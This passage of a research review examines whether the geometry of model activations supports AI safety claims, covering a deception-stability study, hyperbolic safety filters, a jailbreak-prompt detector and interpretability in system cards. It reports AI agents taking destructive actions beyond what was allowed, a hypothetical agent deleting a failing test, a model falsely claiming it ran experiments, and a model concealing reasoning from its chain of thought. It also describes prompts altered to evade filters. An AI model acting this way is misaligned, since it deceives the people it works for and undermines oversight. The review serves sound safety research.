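| Smoothed curve | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Passing through real personas produced most of the improvement in consistency, while smoothing mattered more for steady change. Human judges rated the smoothed path's dialogues as more natural than the straight line's for these pairs (3.91 against 3.18 out of 5), but rated them almost equally when the two distances were similar. This is reasonable evidence that a curved path can help with gradual changes of persona, but the study didn't test dangerous traits.

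### Are deceptive answers less stable?

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that honest answers occupy large regions of representation space and deceptive answers occupy small ones. This idea concerns the size and connectedness of regions, not their curvature. In the experiment, models chose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas where honesty has a downside, such as losing a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. The experiment therefore measures whether models recommend deception, not whether they lie to the user.

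Models preferred the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. Deceptive answers were much more likely than honest ones to change after rewording the dilemma, sampling a new response or adding noise to the activations.

The base rate alone could produce much of this asymmetry. Suppose a model gives 80 honest and 20 deceptive answers to 100 dilemmas, and we sample a second set of answers in the same way. If 8 of the deceptive answers become honest, about 8 honest ones must become deceptive to keep the totals the same. The flip rate is then 40% for deceptive answers and 10% for honest ones. A model that usually chose deception would show the opposite pattern. We could conclude that deception is especially fragile only if its flip rate exceeded what the base rate predicts.

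Yuan and colleagues also argue that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the final answer. They asked another model to predict the recommendation from the reasoning, using equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases. It identified about 97% of the honest cases and 53% of the deceptive ones. Its overall accuracy was 75%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and when it predicted deception it was right about 95% of the time. The reasoning therefore contains considerable information about the answer, although Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% figure as no better than chance.

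In the most direct test of the geometry, researchers moved last-layer activations along an arc between two responses that recommended the same kind of option. In Gemma 3 12B, the probability of the chosen answer stayed above 50% along all 192 paths between honest responses, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. The researchers suggest that deceptive regions have holes or are split into separate pieces. In Qwen 3 4B, the probability stayed above 50% along every path when no noise was added. With the most noise, it did so along 172 honest paths and 164 deceptive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

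Holes would be surprising this late in the network. If the activations go straight to the final normalisation and unembedding, the model scores each answer by its dot product with the activation. An answer that scores higher than every alternative at both ends of the arc then does so all the way along, and its probability can't fall below the lower of its two end values. The failures in Gemma must therefore come from a further nonlinear step, or from paths where the probability was already below 50% at one end. The test would be more informative in earlier layers, where more computation follows.

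The analysis of answers during reasoning is better controlled. Yuan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence, asked for its current answer, and compared equal numbers of changes from honest to deceptive and from deceptive to honest. Runs of honest answers were still longer than runs of deceptive ones. This suggests that honest answers are more stable, but it doesn't show that the shape of representation space causes the difference.

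### Bends on the way through the network

*Curved Inference* measures how an activation's path bends from layer to layer in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. This is extrinsic curvature under a flat metric. The paper uses 20 sets of prompts whose neutral and "concern-shifted" versions differ in emotional, moral or other content. In one set, the neutral instruction is to practise a talk "repeatedly", and other versions replace that word with "nervously" or "desperately".

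In Llama, the average curvature was 0.0743 for neutral prompts and 0.0750 for strongly negative ones, an increase of less than 1%. The paper's main comparison averages the absolute change in curvature across tokens and layers. For positive prompts in Llama, this average was 0.0063 with moderate wording and 0.0085 with strong wording (p = 0.006). The strength of the wording made no significant difference for negative prompts in Llama, or for either kind in Gemma.

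Changing any word will alter the route somewhat, so these numbers need a comparison with neutral synonyms, which the paper acknowledges it lacks. The paper also concludes that Llama bends strongly and Gemma weakly, because Llama's curvature is about 2,000 times higher. But curvature has units of one over length, so doubling all of a model's activations would halve the curvature without changing the angle of any turn. Gemma's activations move much further between layers under this metric, so its lower curvature doesn't mean it turns less. Comparing turning angles would be fairer.

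The same arithmetic may explain why curvature was low when activations moved far between layers. The paper interprets this pattern as a trade-off between distance and change of direction. It proposes using spikes in curvature as a real-time warning of risky output, but didn't test whether curvature predicts anything about what the models write.

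## Do safety filters built on curved geometry work better?

Researchers have built several safety filters using ideas from curved geometry. In tests, the filters detect harmful images and prompts, and they outperform competing methods on some datasets, but the experiments don't show that curvature is the reason. HySAC and HyPE use hyperbolic space, with intrinsic curvature built in before training. CurvaLID calculates a quantity called curvature from the words of a prompt, but this is neither intrinsic nor extrinsic curvature in the senses used so far.

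### Safe content near the centre

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, CVPR 2025) introduced HySAC, a pretrained CLIP model fine-tuned on the ViSU dataset. ViSU contains 165,000 groups, each with a safe caption, a matching image, and an unsafe version of each. The unsafe versions cover 20 categories, including violence, nudity and drug use.

HySAC maps the encoders' outputs into the Lorentz model, as MERU does. Contrastive losses pull the items in each group together. Entailment losses then put each item in the cone of the one before it, in the order safe caption, safe image, unsafe caption, unsafe image, so safe captions end up nearest the origin and unsafe images farthest away. For convenience, this treats unsafe content as a more specific kind of safe content, although a violent scene isn't a kind of peaceful scene in the way that a poodle is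 a kind of dog. Each group is also a chain of only four items, which would also fit in flat space.

HySAC redirects an unsafe query by moving it straight towards the origin until it reaches a radius typical of safe content, then returning the nearest item. This can also work in flat space. Suppose a safe image and an unsafe image lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances of 0.52 and 0.56. A query in that direction is closer to the safe image once it is less than 0.54 from the origin.

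The table shows how often the correct item came first. In the last two rows, the model had to find the safe counterpart of an unsafe query in a collection that also contained unsafe items. Safe-CLIP is an earlier, flat model fine-tuned on the same dataset to move unsafe content towards its safe counterparts.

| Query and correct result | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption, its image | 36.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% |
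| Unsafe caption, safe image | 2.0% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Unsafe image, safe caption | 4.6% | 19.1% | 42.1% |

HySAC is clearly the best of the three at redirection. It still represents unsafe content, so moving queries outwards also makes it better than CLIP at finding unsafe images (81.1% against 68.4%). Poppi and colleagues planned to omit that option from the released code.

The results on real unsafe images are less impressive. Each of the three test collections contained 10,000 safe images and 1,000 unsafe ones, so picking at random would return a safe image 91% of the time. With unsafe captions as queries, HySAC returned safe images 96%, 94% and 80% of the time, compared with 93%, 93% and 83% for Safe-CLIP. There was no way to check whether the safe results were relevant.

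HySAC can also classify an image as unsafe if the norm of its embedding is above a threshold. Poppi and colleagues report 99.5% accuracy on a set of nude images and 78.9% on a mixed set, higher than five other classifiers. However, their threshold tests show that the first result comes from a threshold of 0.52 and the second from 0.53. At 0.53, HySAC's accuracy on the nude images drops to 89.2%, and at 0.52, its accuracy on the mixed set is only 59.7%. A flat classifier built on CLIP scored 97.3% on the nude images and 76.9% on the mixed set.

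### Does HySAC need curvature?

Hyperbolic space alone doesn't produce the redirection. When Poppi and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP in hyperbolic space, its two redirection scores were 5.1% and 9.8%, lower than the flat version's. Removing the loss that puts unsafe captions in the cones of safe images also took away most of HySAC's advantage.

A flat version of HySAC failed almost completely, but it also had narrower cones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. The half-angle was arcsin(K/|x|) in the flat version and arcsin(2K/(√c |x|)) in HySAC, with K = 0.1 in both. At a norm of 0.53, that gives 11 degrees in the flat version and 22 degrees in HySAC if c = 1. A separate experiment that changed the allowed angle but kept the hyperbolic space shows how much this difference could matter.

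| Version | Safe caption, its image | Unsafe caption, safe image | Unsafe image, safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HySAC | 49.8% | 30.5% | 42.1% |
| HySAC without the safe-to-unsafe loss | 51.0% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| HySAC, half the allowed angle | 37.5% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Flat version | 32.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Halving the angle in hyperbolic space reproduced most of the flat version's failure. Increasing it by 25% also hurt, cutting the last score to 3.6%. The pattern is not perfectly regular, because reducing the angle to a quarter of its original size gave 17.4% and 6.0%, better than halving it did. Still, a method this sensitive to cone width needs a flat control with cones of the same width.

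Byrman and colleagues' flat models performed about as well as their hyperbolic ones. They gave the flat models cones of matching width by replacing K in the flat formula with 2K/√0.1, which is the right value once c has fallen to 0.1. They didn't test HySAC, though one of its developers co-authored their paper.

The HySAC paper doesn't give the final value of the curvature parameter c, but the thresholds show that image norms are close to 0.53. If c stayed at its starting value of 1, the dimensionless radius u is 0.53 and the distortion is 4.4%. c would have to be about 2.5 for the distortion to reach 10%, which Kim and colleagues use as the end of the nearly flat range. If c fell to 0.1, the lowest value allowed, u is 0.17, the distortion is 0.5% and the cones are half-spaces.

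The redirection formula suggests that c did fall. It moves a query to the radius

τ = μ + tanh( (μ − 0.8)/c ) + 1

where μ is the average distance from the origin for the kind of content wanted. If safe captions have an average distance of 0.5, then c = 1 gives τ = 1.21, more than twice as far out as a typical item, so the formula would push queries away from the safe region. With c = 0.1 it gives 0.505, almost exactly the average. If the printed formula matches the code, it works as described only when c is close to 0.1.

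Fine-tuning CLIP in hyperbolic space doesn't always have this effect. In *HyFL-CLIP* (2026), a model for long captions, c fell only from 1 to 0.9994. But that model sets K to 1, so under the usual formula its cones are already half-spaces wherever u is below 2, and lowering the curvature wouldn't widen them there.

### One radius for harmless prompts

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, turn HySAC's text encoder into a filter for prompts. Their detector, HyPE, flags any prompt whose embedding is more than a distance R from the origin. They keep the encoder fixed and learn only R, by minimising

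½R² + (1/(nν)) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

over n harmless prompts, where dᵢ is the distance of prompt i from the origin. The first term shrinks the radius and the second penalises harmless prompts left outside. At the minimum, the share left outside is νR. With their choice of ν = 0.0325 and an R of about 0.5, as HySAC's norms suggest, that is 1.6%.

HyPE's rule doesn't use curvature. The exponential map sends a vector of length r to a point exactly r from the origin, whatever the curvature. HyPE therefore flags a prompt when the Euclidean length of the encoder's scaled output is greater than R, and it would flag the same prompts without the hyperbolic step. Curvature could help only through its effect on the encoder during HySAC's training.

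Maljkovic and colleagues compared HyPE with five other detectors on six datasets. The first three datasets pair harmful prompts with harmless versions, and the other three each contain only one kind. The last column gives the best score by any of the five other detectors on each dataset, so the scores don't all come from the same detector.

| Dataset | Prompts | Measure | HyPE | Best other detector |
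|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 5,000 pairs | F1 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MMA | 905 pairs | F1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SneakyPrompt | 182 pairs | F1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| COCO | Harmless | Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| I2P* | Harmful | Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| NSFW56K | Harmful | Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.95 |

No other detector does this well across all six. For example, the one that comes closest on I2P* and NSFW56K also flags 39% of the harmless COCO captions. HyPE also takes little compute to train, since it learns a single number.

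HyPE's only large lead is on ViSU, the dataset that HySAC was trained on. On the other five datasets, its lead over the best alternative is at most 0.04. Maljkovic and colleagues describe HyPE as trained only on harmless prompts. That is true of its radius, but its encoder comes from HySAC, whose training included unsafe captions and pushed them outwards.

The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the prompts. On ViSU it is about 2%, close to what the formula predicts. On SneakyPrompt, HyPE's precision of 0.68 and recall of 0.93 imply that it flagged about 44% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts in that dataset keep much of the wording of the harmful originals, such as a mention of lingerie in a sentence about dancing. When the researchers translated ViSU into Spanish, French and Italian, HyPE's F1 score fell to 0.81 in each language. On ViSU prompts altered to evade detection,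 its recall fell from 0.98 to 0.67.

### Rewriting the flagged words

A second tool, HyPS, edits the prompts that HyPE flags. It uses integrated gradients, a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output, and adds up the contributions of the tokens in each word. It can then remove the most influential words or replace them with antonyms from a thesaurus, so "naked" might become "clothed". When the thesaurus has no antonym, a language model can supply a harmless substitute.

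After simple removal, HyPE no longer flagged 85% of the prompts. With the thesaurus and language model, the figure was 65%, but more of the original meaning survived. HyPE also guided the edits, so these figures partly measure how well HyPS can get prompts past it. A more independent test used image search with 3,702 unsafe captions that had never returned a safe image as the first result. After rewriting, the first result was safe about 49% of the time with each of the three methods.

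### Geometry and safety training change together

To justify using hyperbolic space, Maljkovic and colleagues trained a similar detector on CLIP embeddings with Euclidean distance. It had an F1 score of 0.66 on ViSU, against 0.98 for HyPE. But HyPE uses embeddings from HySAC, which, unlike CLIP, was trained to separate safe from unsafe captions. That training could explain the whole gap, regardless of geometry.

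The CLIP detector also seems to have been faulty. Its reported precision is 0.08, but its recall of 0.96 and F1 score of 0.66 imply a precision of about 0.50. Half the dataset is harmless, so this means the detector flagged about 95% of the harmless prompts, which it was meant to enclose. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.67. One possible cause is the scale of CLIP's embeddings. The share of harmless prompts left outside is νR, so with the same objective and ν, an R of about 29 would exclude 95% of them. Choosing ν separately for each encoder would avoid this problem.

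A second comparison used the silhouette score to measure how well each encoder separates 23,172 safe and unsafe prompts. If a is a prompt's average distance to its own class and b is its average distance to the other class, the score is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b) over all prompts. It can range from −1 to 1.

| Measure | HySAC | CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
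| Nearest five neighbours in the same class | 91% | 78% | 60% |

HySAC's silhouette score is higher than CLIP's but still small. A score of 0.08 means roughly that a prompt is 8% closer to its own class than to the other. HyPE can still get good results because the silhouette score uses distances in all directions, most of which reflect topic, while HyPE uses only distance from the origin.

Safe-CLIP's low scores aren't evidence against flat space either. It was trained to bring unsafe content close to safe content, so its classes should overlap. The three models' scores reflect their different training goals, so a fair test of geometry would keep the goal fixed. For example, researchers could train a flat version of HySAC with matched cones on ViSU and fit HyPE's radius to it. A linear probe trained on CLIP embeddings of the same safe and unsafe captions would show how well a much simpler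 filter performs with the same labels.

### What CurvaLID calls curvature

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter meant to detect prompts designed to get past a language model's safety training. Without using the protected model, the filter passes the prompt's word embeddings through a small network trained to identify which of four datasets of ordinary questions and instructions a prompt comes from.

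For each pair of consecutive words, with vectors u and v in one of that network's layers, they define

TextCurv = θ / (1/|u| + 1/|v|)

where θ is the angle between u and v. This differs from the curvature of a path through the words. Doubling all the vectors would halve a path's curvature, but it doubles TextCurv. Also, θ is the angle between the words' positions as seen from the origin, not between successive steps, so words along a straight line can have a high TextCurv. For the points (1, 0) and (1, 1), which lie on a vertical line with other points such as (1, 2), it is 0.46. TextCurv therefore combines how much consecutive words differ in direction with how long their vectors are.

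The average TextCurv was only about 10% higher for adversarial prompts than for ordinary ones in the raw word embeddings, but 37% to 41% higher in the small network's layers. Longer vectors for unfamiliar text could produce some of this difference even if the angles stayed the same.

CurvaLID's other measure is local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. The standard estimate is μ/(w − μ), where μ is the average distance from a prompt to its k nearest neighbours and w is the distance to the furthest of them. The estimate is 3 when μ is 75% of w, and 19 when μ is 95% of w. A point far from every cluster can also score high, because its neighbours are all about equally far away. Adversarial prompts averaged 19.5 and ordinary ones 3.5, but this may only mean that adversarial prompts are unlike anything in the four ordinary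 datasets.

A small classifier combines these measures. It classified 99.2% of 2,519 prompts correctly and caught every adversarial one. When Yung and colleagues trained it without adversarial examples, accuracy was about 90%. However, the ordinary and adversarial prompts came from different datasets, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising their style. This problem is clearer in a test in nine other languages, which paired harmful prompts in each language with ordinary prompts from the same four English datasets. A filter that flagged everything not written in English would have scored almost perfectly.

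### Filtering prompts and judging models

HyPE and CurvaLID classify a prompt before the protected model processes it, so their detection scores would be exactly the same if a developer replaced that model with a deceptive one. Good scores are therefore evidence about which kinds of prompt a filter can detect, but not about the model's goals.

This matters most when the prompt is harmless. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test instead. The request contains nothing for a prompt filter to block, and the agent deletes the test after the filter has run. Running HyPE on the agent's report wouldn't help much either, because HySAC's radius reflects the categories in ViSU, such as violence and nudity. A false statement that the program now works could be as close to the origin as a true one.

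## How much can geometry tell us about what a model will do?

The shapes in a model's activations reveal little on their own about what the model will do. Two mathematical papers show that networks can compute the same function with very different geometries, and different functions with the same geometry. To predict how a model will handle a harmless request, a developer needs evidence about the model itself, and Goodfire argues that these shapes are an essential part of that evidence. Researchers can use geometry to find where to intervene, but a claim about safety needs several further steps, most of which require evidence other than geometry.

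### Representations as data structures

The opening essay of Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes geometric structures as the data structures of neural networks. Ordinary programs keep information in data structures, such as lists and lookup tables, and their operations turn old structures into new ones. Someone who didn't know what bits are could explain part of how a laptop sorts numbers, but never all of it. Goodfire argues that developers who fully understood both a model's representations and its computation could know exactly when it will fail, debug it and audit it with confidence.

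In one of Goodfire's examples, words lie along a curve in a language model according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Goodfire lists 23 sparse autoencoder directions that together reconstruct this curve. The directions' automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and human evolutionary history, but none of them refers to rhyme, so an auditor relying on the labels might miss the pattern.

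The software analogy also shows the limits of this approach. Two programs can sort the same list using different data structures, and a payroll program and a fraud-detection program can use the same table of salaries. Goodfire accounts for this by arguing that researchers need to understand the computation as well as the representation. But for large models, they usually know much less about the computation.

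### The same function with different distances

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two linear layers. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden activation W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂W₁x. As with queries and keys in attention, we can reshape the hidden activations without affecting the output by replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix.

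Braun and colleagues derived a formula that describes every optimal solution to a task. For a task where the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, they found weights that solve it perfectly while the items' activations form the shape of an elephant, so a network can solve a hierarchical task without a hierarchical geometry. They then reshaped a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the digit it predicted for any training image.

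Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a feature of the input, and its readout weights determine how that feature affects the output. The paper examines a broad class of changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged for every possible input. All of them come down to three operations on the features, or their reverses:

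- Adding a feature, for example with a new neuron whose readout weight is zero.
- Duplicating a feature by replacing one neuron with several copies that share its readout weight.
- Scaling a feature by multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by some number and dividing its readout weight by the same number.

Scaling by any positive number works for ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an incoming total of z. A small ReLU network shows the effect of each operation. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each be +1 or −1, and the network has to detect whether they differ. It can do this with two neurons:

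h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The output is 1 if the inputs differ and −1 if they match. The input (+1, −1) has the hidden activation (2, 0), and (−1, +1) has (0, 2). The two matching inputs, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), both have (0, 0). The table shows how three changes affect the distances between activations.

| Change to the network | Between the two matching inputs | Between the two differing inputs | From (−1, −1) to (+1, −1) |
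|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Four copies of h₁, each with readout weight 1/4 | 0 | 4.47 | 4 |
| h₁ scaled by 10, with readout weight 1/10 | 0 | 20.1 | 20 |
| New neuron max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂), with readout weight 0 | 20 | 2.83 | 2 |

For any given input, all four networks produce the same output. But in the last network, the representations of the two matching inputs are ten times as far apart as those of (−1, −1) and (+1, −1), which get different answers.

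The same operations can change curvature. If a network has one neuron, max(0, x), its activations for x from 0 to 2 lie on a straight line. If we add the neuron max(0, x − 1) with a readout weight of zero, the line turns by 45 degrees at x = 1. Scaling the new neuron by 10 increases the turn to 84 degrees. This curvature is extrinsic and concentrated at the corner, and it doesn't affect the output.

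Theiss and colleagues took the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs and correlated these numbers with a reference set. They proved that a wide enough ReLU network can bring the correlation as close as we like to 1 or −1, whatever function it computes and whatever the reference. The proof requires the inputs to span as many dimensions as possible, which is six for seven inputs. For seven such inputs, 20 extra neurons are enough, so a network could give them the similarities of an evenly spaced ring, or nearly the reverse, without changing any output.

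Researchers constructed these examples, but ordinary training also produces different geometries for the same task. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron networks from random weights to detect whether two inputs differ, and 296 reached almost zero error. Their solutions fell into six main types, which formed two families. The similarities between input representations in one family were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. One family resembles the network above, which computes |x₁ − x₂| − 1, and the other resembles a network that computes 1 − |x₁ + x₂|. These functions agree on the four training inputs but can differ on others, such as (3, 0), where they give 2 and −2. The task therefore doesn't determine the geometry, and the constructed examples show that even the complete function doesn't.

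### The same distances with opposite answers

We can also change the function a network computes without changing the geometry of its hidden layer. If we change the small network's output to 1 − h₁ − h₂, every answer is reversed, but the hidden activations stay the same, and so do their distances, angles and curvatures. No measurement of the hidden layer alone could distinguish the two networks.

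Researchers often compare two networks by using linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. Braun and colleagues found that, in linear networks, the accuracy of this prediction depended mainly on how tightly the two solutions were constrained, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. A close match is therefore weak evidence that two models will behave alike. This matters if a developer wants to argue that a new model is safe because its representations match those of a trusted one.

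### When a function has only one geometry

Both papers also show that the ambiguity can disappear if we consider only networks with small weights. In the example, scaling h₁ by α gives it incoming weights of α and −α and a readout weight of 1/α. The sum of their squares is

2α² + 1/α²

This total is 3 for the original neuron and about 200 when α is 10. Its minimum is 2.83, when α is 0.84. An unused neuron adds to the total without helping, so minimising the total removes it. Duplicate neurons may remain, but at the minimum they together contribute the same distances as a single neuron would. The distances in the table's three columns must then be 0, 2.38 and 1.68.

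At this minimum, each feature affects the geometry in proportion to how strongly the network uses it. Theiss and colleagues prove that the geometry is unique if the features' contributions satisfy a condition of linear independence. All six solution types satisfy this condition.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is one reason to expect trained networks to come close to such solutions. Braun and colleagues also prove that a closely related rule, which minimises the size of the activations and readout weights, gives the linear networks that best withstand random errors in their weights. Large activations amplify errors in the readout weights, and large readout weights amplify errors in the incoming weights. Good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs don't narrow the geometry in this way.

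However, the two rules generally give different geometries for the same function. They agree if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but real data rarely meet that condition.

Uniqueness also works in only one direction. It lets us predict the geometry from the function, but not the function from the geometry. For linear networks, we can write the function as USVᵀ, where V contains the input directions that the network responds to, S contains the strength of each response, and U contains the output directions that they produce. If X is the matrix of inputs, the solution with the smallest weights has hidden activations whose dot products are

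XᵀVSVᵀX

U does not appear in this formula, so two networks can respond to the same distinctions with the same strength and have identical geometry, yet produce entirely different outputs. The same is true of the ReLU network and its reversed version, because changing the sign of a readout weight doesn't change its size. Even in this favourable case, geometry shows how strongly a network uses a distinction but not for what purpose.

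Interventions can supply some of the missing information. In the last network in the table, setting the new neuron to zero for the input (+1, +1) moves the activation by 20 units but leaves the output unchanged. Setting h₁ to zero for (+1, −1) moves the activation by only 2 units but changes the answer from 1 to −1. In the reversed network, the same intervention changes the answer from −1 to 1, which distinguishes the two networks. Researchers used interventions in a similar way to show that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers, although it also represents the months in a circle.

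### What is still unproved for transformers

The proofs for nonlinear networks cover only networks with one hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues do not analyse the extra freedom that several layers might create, and they do not claim that their operations are the only ways to preserve a function.

Transformers have some of this freedom. We can duplicate neurons in an MLP's hidden layer, or add unused ones, without affecting anything later in the network. The residual stream is more constrained because it is rescaled before each layer, so adding a large unused component would shrink everything else and could change the output. Neither paper proves how much freedom remains in the residual stream, or that weight decay leads a transformer to a unique geometry.

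Theiss and colleagues argue that large models needn't have less freedom, even though harder tasks should have fewer solutions. If models grow along with the difficulty of their tasks, they say, the additional neurons create more ways to compute the same function.

The proofs describe possible networks, which may be very different from those that training usually produces. The geometry of trained networks is not arbitrary. For example, their representations of the months form a circle. But word statistics can explain that circle, so it is better evidence about the training text than about what a model does with the circle.

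### From a shape to a safety claim

Suppose a developer finds a curve of activations that seems to track deception, and wants to use it to argue that a model will not deceive its users. That argument has several premises, and the curve's shape helps support only some of them.

The curve has to represent deception and not something that accompanies it. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle could be the days of the week or the notes of a musical scale, and researchers know which because they chose the prompts. A probe for lying may have learned to recognise a prompt template rather than lying. Geometry can show that two things we call by one name have separate representations, but researchers need labelled examples to learn what each represents.

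The model also has to use the curve when it deceives. Geometry helps most here, because researchers can use it to decide what to change and what effect to expect. But an effect in one situation may not carry over to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action, added vectors to the residual stream and let the model continue. Adding features related to breaking rules made destructive actions more likely in some contexts but less likely in others, because there it drew attention to the violation and led to caution or refusal. These interventions used straight directions, but changing a curved representation could have equally varied effects.

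Next, the developer has to rule out other routes to deception, because even a clear curve doesn't show that the model has no other way to deceive. Researchers can delete the curve's subspace and check whether deception stops, but only in the situations they test. If a model deceives no one in 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of deception could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. That limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

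Finally, the finding has to hold for new inputs and after further training. Braun and colleagues randomly changed the weights of linear networks while keeping their outputs the same. A linear decoder fitted to the original activations quickly lost accuracy. A deception probe could fail in the same way after an update. It would be more dangerous if training changed only the layers after the monitored one, because the curve would look exactly as it did before while the model used it differently. Random changes aren't a realistic model of training, so we can't infer from them how often either problem occurs. To find out, developers would have to repeat the interventions after each round of training.

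Even if all these premises hold, we can't tell from the shape alone whether the model's goal is acceptable. A model needs some representation of deception to recognise a scam, and a model that warns people about lies could use the same curve as a model that lies. A model may also represent an action as wrong and still take it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of the transgression at the time.

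To judge an action, we need a standard from outside the representation, such as what the user authorised or what the law allows. Whether deleting a file is acceptable, for example, can depend on who gave permission. Geometry might show whether the model represents that permission, and interventions might show whether the model acts on it, but people still have to decide what permission the action requires.

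### What developers use in real assessments

Anthropic already uses evidence from activations in its safety assessments, but the methods it describes rely on directions and written descriptions, and don't measure curvature or fit manifolds. For Mythos Preview, it lists sparse autoencoder features, vectors for emotions and personas, steering by adding a vector, and a model trained to describe activations in words. For Claude Opus 4.6, it also mentions attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output.

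These methods have produced useful evidence without anyone knowing the shape of the representations. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which the activity of features for concepts such as deception or unsafe behaviour was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. In one case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing became active as it considered doing so.

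Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that evidence from a model's internals matters because a sufficiently clever model could hide its intentions from behavioural tests. The card's section on internals uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation, and reports no measurements of shape or curvature. In one example, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy won decisively "in my runs". The model had no way to run code, and the explanations of its activations described the experiment as invented.

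Written explanations can describe what an activation is about, which shape alone can't show, but they can be wrong. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warns that its earlier version of this method may invent details, and gives more weight to concepts that recur across several tokens. Geometry could help check these explanations. To test an explanation that the model is tracking how certain it is, for example, researchers could look for an ordered set of activations and see whether moving along it changes the model's answers as expected.

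The case for a model's safety draws on much more than its activations. The argument about sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes expectations based on earlier models and training incentives, as well as the results of an alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview also covers monitoring during training, and capabilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways others can't follow. Geometric evidence could become part of an alignment assessment if it predicted failures that other methods missed. Developers may already be testing this without publishing the results.

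Better evidence from inside models would be valuable because their written reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, and less likely to include incriminating information there. It concludes that it is important to develop auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. For now, behaviour can still outweigh reassuring evidence from activations. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in its September analysis of a model's internals, but it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.
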